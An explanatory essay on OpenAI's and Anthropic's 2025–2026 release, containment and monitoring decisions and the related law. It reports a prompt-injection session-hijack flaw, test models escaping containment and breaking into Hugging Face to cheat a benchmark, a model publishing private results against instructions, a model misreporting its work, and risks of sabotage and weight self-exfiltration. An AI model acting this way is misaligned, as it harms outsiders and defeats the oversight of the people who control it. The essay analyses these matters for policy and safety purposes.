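Anthropic released computer use on a model that was still below its higher safety level. OpenAI's recent decisions show what happens when a company releases capable features that have reached a higher level, with the protections that level requires. They include four, made between July 2025 and September 2026, about products at or near the High and Critical levels of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI released three and held back the fourth.

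OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises the leaders who make release decisions. Since April 2025, it has reviewed one report on a model's abilities and another on its safeguards.

### ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and completes tasks on a virtual computer. OpenAI had no firm evidence that the agent could help an amateur make a weapon, but treated it as High in biology as a precaution. The framework therefore required safeguards before launch. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse dangerous questions, ran classifiers on its conversations and set up a procedure for dealing with abusive accounts. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had begun preparing in June, when it saw its models approaching the threshold.

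Government institutes in the US and UK did some of the testing. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes joint tests of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and a search for security flaws in the agent. US CAISI had early access to learn how the system worked but tested attacks on it only after release. It found two previously unknown flaws that a skilled attacker could have combined with prompt injection to take over a user's session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time.

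The High rating had led OpenAI to add safeguards against people trying to make bioweapons, but those safeguards don't protect users from having their agents hijacked. The framework did not require CAISI's search for flaws. CAISI might have found these flaws before OpenAI released the agent to the public if it had started its attacks during the early-access period.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model the company released with a High classification in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold.

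Fortune (2026) reported that on launch day OpenAI had refusal training, automated monitoring, a programme that gave trusted customers access to advanced abilities, and a process for acting against attackers. OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits to developers working on cyber defence. As with computer use, it left part of the defence against hijacking to the customer. Users of its cloud coding agent could choose which websites the agent might visit, and OpenAI told them in *GPT-5.3-Codex* to limit it to trusted sites because internet access could expose it to prompt injection.

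The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, then complained about a different protection, saying that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore California law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the framework requires special safeguards for models with High cyber ability, to stop them from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. Midas found no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before the launch.

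OpenAI replied that Midas had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous but said it had clarified in the launch documents that the extra safeguards apply only if a model also has "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI's tests had indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, and its Safety Advisory Group had concluded the same. The company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute tests.

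Midas answered that an older, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks unaided, and that a company should fix an ambiguous rule before a launch. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, found the rule unambiguous.

OpenAI may always have intended to read its framework this way, but it handled two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It could not show that the model had reached High in cyber, so it assumed the model had and added safeguards. For autonomy, which it also could not reliably measure, it accepted a reassuring result and left safeguards out. A reader of the framework could not have predicted that difference.

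The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public finding on the complaint appears to have followed.

### How the law gives these policies force

Midas could make a legal complaint because California's SB 53 requires major developers to follow their published safety frameworks and forbids them from making misleading statements about whether they do. Penalties for violations may run into millions of dollars. The act concerns catastrophic risks, which it defines as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than the one in Anthropic's first policy.

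The company still decides what its framework promises. Tyler Johnston, who founded Midas, described the legal minimum as adopting a plan of the company's choice, being honest about it and changing it when necessary. A developer that made a strict promise can therefore break the law by doing something that would be legal for a competitor that promised less. This gives companies a reason to write vaguely, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how vague wording can help them.

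European law goes further in principle. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Companies that sign the act's voluntary code of practice commit to writing and following a safety framework, and can use the code to show that they comply with the act. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Because the act itself contains the duty to reduce risk, the Commission could object to a weak policy even if the company had followed it fully.

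In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document for these legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It draws on the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI continued to call the foundation of its approach and which includes practices beyond what the law requires. Having two documents could make it harder to tell which promises a regulator can enforce. The new framework also covers "loss of control", including cases in which a model evades its developer's controls, as happened at OpenAI two months later.

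### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two OpenAI models being tested on their hacking ability escaped their supposedly isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, they were cheating on the test, whose answers Hugging Face held. One was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual guardrails, and the other was a more capable model that had never been released. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the attack until a week later and has since deactivated the unreleased model.

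In this case the company tested the feature in private first, as critics of early release generally advise, and the test harmed an outsider.

The condition for early general release set out earlier, (*q* × *r* − *r0*) × *H* > *C* + *A*, includes the harm done by public use (*C*) but omits any harm done by private testing. That harm cancels out because OpenAI needs hacking tests to find out which level a model has reached, so it would have run them whatever its plans for release. Subtracting the harm from private tests on the right-hand side, which would make general release look better, would be right only if public release removed the need for private testing.

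Supporters of early release have a better point about safeguards. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that OpenAI admitted it had intentionally left safeguards off during the test. OpenAI later tested whether the protections on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident, and concluded that they would have. If so, ordinary customers were using a safer system than OpenAI's researchers were. The claim is plausible, although OpenAI ran the check knowing what had gone wrong, which makes success easier.

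However, researchers have to turn off some safeguards to test the worst a model can do, because a model that refuses every hacking task reveals little about its skill. Such tests have to rely on containment instead. Private testing is still good advice as long as the developer can keep the model inside the test and notices quickly when it gets out.

OpenAI's framework did not require safeguards while GPT-5.6 Sol was in development, when protection was most needed. OpenAI rated the model High, and the framework requires safeguards during development only for Critical models.

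### Risks from models used only inside the company

Besides testing unreleased models, developers give them real work, such as writing the code for their successors. This creates risks that don't depend on a public launch. An employee could misuse a version without guardrails. A model could covertly sabotage experiments or mislead researchers about their results, which is hard to detect when nobody yet knows the right answer. It could also copy its own weights to an outside server. Weight security usually means keeping human thieves out, but preventing this kind of copying requires restricting a model that is already inside the developer's systems.

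There was some evidence for these worries before July. Transformer describes an unreleased OpenAI model that ignored an instruction to keep its test results private and posted them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI withdrew the model until it had improved its safeguards. The law didn't require this, and one employee took it as a good sign that the company had given up a popular research tool for safety reasons. But OpenAI didn't disclose the incident until at least ten weeks after it happened, and in the meantime it publicised the same model's mathematical achievements.

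Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that models inside AI companies may not have gone through much safety testing and may run without internal safeguards. He therefore doubted that the evaluations published before a launch reflect how companies have used their models. The problem also extends to Anthropic. Gioino notes that Claude models broke into three organisations during tests that the company ran without its public monitoring.

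The law has few rules for this stage. California's SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use and to review its protections before using a model extensively. The largest developers must also send the state reports on that risk, by default every three months. The state does not specify what the reports must contain, and legislators dropped a requirement to publish them after companies opposed it. Even the Hugging Face attack apparently fell below the threshold for a reportable incident under SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. From January 2028, Illinois will require outside auditors to check whether companies follow their plans, but not whether the plans are adequate.

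California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under more general laws on 16 November 2026. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its tests. He also calls OpenAI's public safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to order changes to its practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the deception claim succeeds, courts could hold a company to the safety promises in its blog posts as well as those in its official framework.

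IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had told Bonta's office it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, so an order to change its practices or give up profits would matter far more to OpenAI. The company replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI developer has identified. No court had ruled on the allegations when the state sued.

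In his complaint, Bonta blames a culture of rapid development, while OpenAI's leaders have long defended broad access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compared AI with cars, which society made safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws without stopping people from driving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that the danger from internal models is more like an aircraft crashing on bystanders during a test flight. Both comparisons can be right because they describe different stages, and the measures that make driving safer do not protect people under a prototype's flight path.

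### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish when given only a general goal.

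Critical models need safeguards during development, so OpenAI immediately paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, strengthened the protection and encryption of the model's weights, and extended monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown.

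In response to Hugging Face, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

Monitoring became faster and more expensive. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If this works as planned, a dangerous run should stop within about an hour, whereas the Hugging Face attack allegedly lasted two and a half days. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

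On 1 September, OpenAI officially rated Astra Critical. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI began the rollout on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. The framework required OpenAI to show that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risks of people using Astra for attacks and of Astra acting without permission.

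OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of harmful requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5 per cent it did not refuse would still have to get past the classifiers and account monitoring. To test for unauthorised behaviour, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the hacking test behind the July incident and gave the models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI did not give the number of tests, so readers cannot tell how reliable Astra's result is.

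OpenAI reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers and planned to give defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The safeguards on the general version could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) explains that ChatGPT users might have to review a flagged action, while a task running through the API would stop.

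This arrangement combines general and restricted release. OpenAI could learn from public use about most of what Astra does while testing its dangerous capabilities with selected users. The arrangement depends on the safeguards that separate the two versions, because a customer with a good enough jailbreak can make the general version behave much like the restricted one.

OpenAI had promised to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test Astra, but OpenAI itself decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Almost seven months had passed since its first launch at the High level in cyber, about as long as Anthropic had between releasing computer use and releasing its first ASL-3 model. OpenAI had improved its cyber safeguards with each launch in that period, which supports the idea that releases at one level can help a company prepare for the next. But it still had to delay parts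 of Astra's development because its research environment was not ready.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in a statement reported in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model fell short in staying within its authorised task and in telling users what work it had done. She described a trade-off between respecting limits and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when the model meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

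Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the first Astra its most aligned model and singled out its respect for such limits. The improvement did not fully carry over to the next version. This counts against any argument that relies on lessons from one model to make the next one safe, though OpenAI's tests caught the problem before release.

Jain cited the company's "extremely high bar" for safety and alignment rather than a particular requirement in the Preparedness Framework. Outsiders cannot tell whether the framework forbade the release or OpenAI went beyond its requirements. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of how the company makes such choices. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, compared releasing the model to selling a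 car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that OpenAI had not published enough to show how likely this model was to cause harm.

### Separate reviews before internal use and release

By 18 November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal deployment, and another before it could move to external deployment. An internal launch now needs its own approval because a model that is safe enough to study in a sealed environment may not be safe enough to work on the company's code.

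OpenAI no longer gives its leading models live internet access in training, and it has teams of its strongest models look for ways to escape the training environment. Models deployed internally have access to the internet, company messages and code, so OpenAI relies more on their alignment and on controls that block particular actions.

The new containment had already failed once. On 20 September, a configuration error gave a model in training limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has since built Control Room, a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

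The three-stage scheme fills the main gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed, but OpenAI's staff still carry out the reviews. OpenAI wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and that a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. This wording doesn't commit OpenAI to reviewing every decision with the group.

Outsiders will examine part of this process. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which study AI models and their safety. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement learning run. These assessments focus on training and internal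 use, which earlier outside testing mostly missed.

Altman had promised in September to give such assessors access like that of employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the access over time. Apollo will send six people for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi notes that OpenAI cannot demand cuts to Apollo's reports merely because a finding is unfavourable, but can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence.

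OpenAI has put much of its new approach in blog posts while it works on the revised Preparedness Framework it promised in August. At the end of September, it published guidelines on alignment training, containment and monitoring, and said it was working on a framework to codify these practices. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no revised Preparedness Framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. Until OpenAI writes the three-stage reviews into a framework that SB 53 obliges it to follow, it can probably drop them more easily than the older rules they improve on.

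## Anthropic in November 2026: delaying training until security improves

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Anthropic had released its computer use feature first and worked on the safety problems afterwards, but this time it wanted better security before training the model.

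In the month before the announcement, Anthropic gave different answers about whether it had crossed its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research.

### The AI research threshold

AI companies increasingly use their models to help build new ones. If each model does more of this work and the next arrives sooner as a result, developers have less and less time to check a model before it starts helping to build its successor. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, models build their successors without human involvement. Anthropic says its models cannot do this yet.

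The threshold comes well before that point. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes it as the moment when AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. KultureGeek's *Anthropic estime que Claude pourrait bientôt s'auto-améliorer... en partie*, based on Anthropic's share prospectus, describes it slightly differently, as overall progress about twice as fast as it would be without a large contribution from AI.

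Outsiders had doubted Anthropic's assessments of the risk from automated research for some time. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. In August, Anthropic rated the risk "low", but with less confidence than before, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). One reason was that its models had reached the top of its best tests, which could no longer measure how much a new model had improved. Anthropic also reported that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2", and it invited METR to investigate.

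### METR's investigation

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. It had access to training data, the scores of unreleased models and about 15 interviews with staff. Its best estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

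The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained on this index at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The calculation includes three internal models that, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, finished training between July and October. Anthropic's published estimates had also been rising, from at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 system card to 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card.

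METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the speed-up. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though with great uncertainty. Most of AI's contribution came from models assisting human researchers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that employees estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but that METR treated this as very weak evidence. Employees had answered quickly, and one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

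The philosopher Toby Ord read the index differently. Anthropic's Mythos models came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he put the speed-up at about 1.4. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the index was only the public part of METR's case. METR noted that progress before October 2025 might have been unusually slow, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to grade.

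Readers cannot settle this dispute because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from METR's report of about 100 pages, and it cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That danger is real, but the cuts leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models.

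### Had Anthropic crossed the threshold?

Even if METR's central figures are right, whether the threshold is met depends on how one reads it. If progress is now twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI therefore multiplies the pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. That falls short of the doubling in KultureGeek's version, but making two years of progress in one year would still meet Rodriguez's. If progress is three times as fast, with the same AI share, AI multiplies the pace by about 2.1 and both versions are met.

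Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes her view. Anthropic's own answer changed within days:

- On 2 November, it warned in its prospectus that it might soon reach the threshold.
- On 9 November, it released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a system card in which it judged that this model had not met the threshold.
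- On 10 November, it amended the prospectus to say that it now considered the threshold met.

The last two statements are compatible because the system card assesses one model, while the prospectus, according to Rodriguez, relies on the current pace of progress and on what Anthropic expects from its next models. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* explains that the policy covers acceleration the company anticipates as well as acceleration it has observed. Anthropic could therefore decide that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold and still have to act as if the model had crossed it.

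The verdict on Mythos 5.2 is still open to challenge. METR's estimate referred to an internal model called Model 4, while Mythos 5.2 is a variant of the earlier Model 3. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi considers the two reasonably close in ability and argues that Anthropic could not confidently place Mythos 5.2 below the threshold so soon after METR's report. The objection is sound because METR's range extends well to either side of 2. Anthropic's 2024 policy required it to treat a model as over a threshold if it could not show otherwise, and the prospectus comes closer to that standard than the system card does.

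Anthropic also had different incentives when it wrote the two documents. Investors can sue over a prospectus that understates a risk, so Anthropic's lawyers had reason to prefer the more alarming answer there.

### What the policy requires once the threshold is met

Crossing the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. Version 3.0 of its policy instead calls for security research, records of AI development, alignment tests and outside review. KultureGeek's summary of the prospectus also mentions company-wide monitoring of work, automated attempts to break Anthropic's safeguards and highly secured infrastructure.

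Rodriguez wants Anthropic to have security that could stop the world's best-resourced hackers, and counts this among Anthropic's commitments. But in version 3.0, Anthropic recommended such security to the industry without promising to adopt it itself. Anthropic said in the prospectus that it was evaluating the implications of having crossed the line.

The policy promises a delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead or its competitors are careful, and neither condition seems to be met. Amodei wrote that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", and several of them reported over the summer that their models had escaped from tests. In other situations, Anthropic says only that it would consider a pause.

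### The three measures of 30 November

Amodei's essay describes three measures that are easy to confuse:

| Measure | What Anthropic holds back | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Pretraining of its next model | From November to January, or longer | Weight security and alignment |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | Misuse by customers |
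| Waiting period | Use of a new frontier model to help build later ones | 14 days for each model | Time to study the model first |

Anthropic's six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first stage of training, and its pause on public release has no end date. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, confuses the two and reports that the release is delayed by six weeks.

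Better protection is most useful if it is ready before there are weights to steal. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, Anthropic has moved "dozens" of employees to security, safeguards and alignment and is moving over 100 more. It is also setting up highly restricted computing clusters.

Anthropic's latest public model could be valuable to a thief because it is good at finding software flaws. In a test on 1,829 known flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent. Classifiers block many hacking requests from customers using Fable 5.2, the widely available version of the same model. But the classifiers are separate from the model, so someone who stole the weights could run it without them.

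The case for spending more time on alignment is less obvious from the published results. In tests covering more than 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the test environment 3.1 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5. The environment was deliberately weakened, and a model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping it. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 suspected more often than other recent Claude models that they were being tested. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

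**The release pause.** Amodei wrote that Anthropic's classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The company also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. It had restricted Mythos Preview in April, but its employees could still use that model widely.

A model that advances the frontier must wait 14 days after training before it may take part in research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend the wait. Anthropic's last three internal models finished training roughly one or two months apart, so under a 90-day rule each would still have been waiting when its successor was ready. A 14-day wait gives people some time to examine a model, but it would slow the development of new models much less.

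### Amodei's proposal for a law

Amodei also called for a law "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve to match. He considered limiting the computing power companies use for AI research, but preferred the first approach because it rewards developers for building safer technology. He suggested that a federal centre for AI standards could decide when a pause is necessary.

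This is close to the commitment that Anthropic dropped in February, but it would bind every developer, so a careful company would not fall behind. Government enforcement would also reduce the pressure on Anthropic's staff that Karnofsky described. The law would still depend on good measurements, and after eleven weeks inside the company, METR could not tell whether AI research there was going 1.3 or 3 times as fast as before.

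Amodei proposed other rules that could help with this. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, these include mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and independent evaluators with "employee-like access" to AI companies. Anthropic has already brought in METR, SecureBio and Accenture as such evaluators.

### Can outsiders check the delay?

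The claim that Anthropic delayed pretraining by six weeks is true only if the company was ready to start in November, a date that comes from Amodei. Large training runs can slip for ordinary reasons, such as late hardware or unfinished research, and a company could describe such a slip as a safety measure. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, and transferring more than 100 employees would be a large commitment of staff just to support a false story. But the public can't compare the new date with the old plan.

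Anthropic also decides when the delay ends. Amodei said the company would extend it "if we are not satisfied" by January, but he gave no measurable standard. The public also has to rely on Anthropic's own judgment of its classifiers, and its confidence in its safeguards has been wrong before. According to ai.rud.is, the August Risk Report disclosed an eleven-month gap in classifier coverage that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. Embedded evaluators could make these decisions easier to trust if they can publish more than METR could in November.

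Sceptics can also point out that Anthropic kept selling new models. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before the essay, and reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than its predecessor. Better classifiers block fewer harmless requests by mistake, so this drop does not mean the protection was weaker, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Classifiers that are good enough for Fable 5.2 can also be too weak for its successors. Still, the pause affected products that customers did not yet have, and Anthropic's existing business could continue as usual.

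That business gives Anthropic strong reasons to resume quickly. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports purchase commitments and leases of $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, more than twice the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion. On the day of Amodei's essay, its shares rose 15.9 per cent. One day's trading cannot show what investors thought of the delay, but it gives little reason to expect them to punish Anthropic for it.

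The measures count against one earlier criticism. thezvi had concluded from the original prospectus, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that Anthropic would slow down only together with the rest of the industry, and that its business plan depended on AI improving AI. In November, Anthropic accepted a delay without waiting for its rivals. But the delay was small compared with the speed-up METR had found. A company working at twice its earlier pace makes an extra year's worth of progress every year, and in a six-week halt it loses about twelve weeks of progress at the old rate. Anthropic probably lost less than that, because it could keep improving its existing models during the halt.

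### Objections to slowing down

Others oppose a slowdown altogether. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who objected that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who would control it. Le Pogam also expects rules written for large laboratories to protect them from new competitors, because large laboratories can afford the lawyers. His first objection applies to any regulator with the power to halt a technology, and a law could partly address it by requiring appeals, fixed time limits and published reasons. The second is harder for Amodei to answer, because he runs one of the companies that would benefit.

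Rivals may also continue their own work during a delay. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei estimated that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a voluntary six-week delay could use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead. He accepts part of this objection. He called a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable" and argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He hopes Anthropic's example will lead other companies to adopt similar practices.

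People who expect superintelligence soon think a six-week delay is far too short. Shlegeris now thinks there is about a one in three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within a year, and that AI systems would then probably take over. On that view, a short delay is useful mainly if it leads to a law or a longer pause.

### How the reasoning differs from October 2024

In October 2024, Anthropic relied on its model being too weak to do catastrophic harm. By November 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. Google's Gemini, for example, got into three companies' systems in May by guessing passwords or finding them in public files, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The known incidents had no major consequences. They happened before or outside any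 public release, so releasing features early to customers would not have prevented them.

Faster progress also leaves less time to use early lessons. At twice the pace, the seven months between computer use and Anthropic's first ASL-3 model would shrink to three and a half, but people would not necessarily find, fix and test safeguards any faster. Anthropic has become somewhat more willing to wait. In February 2025, its staff feared that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons, and Amodei delayed the launch for almost a week of tests while rivals prepared their own models. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) reports that he called the decision "painful".

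The training delay also addresses a different kind of security, protecting the weights from a foreign intelligence service, which takes engineers, new computing clusters and time rather than customer feedback. A delay before training can provide all three without exposing a more valuable model to theft.

The release pause has more in common with the case for computer use, because classifiers do improve with experience of real misuse. Anthropic had been gaining that experience with Fable since June, but in November it still judged its classifiers too weak for the models it wanted to release next.
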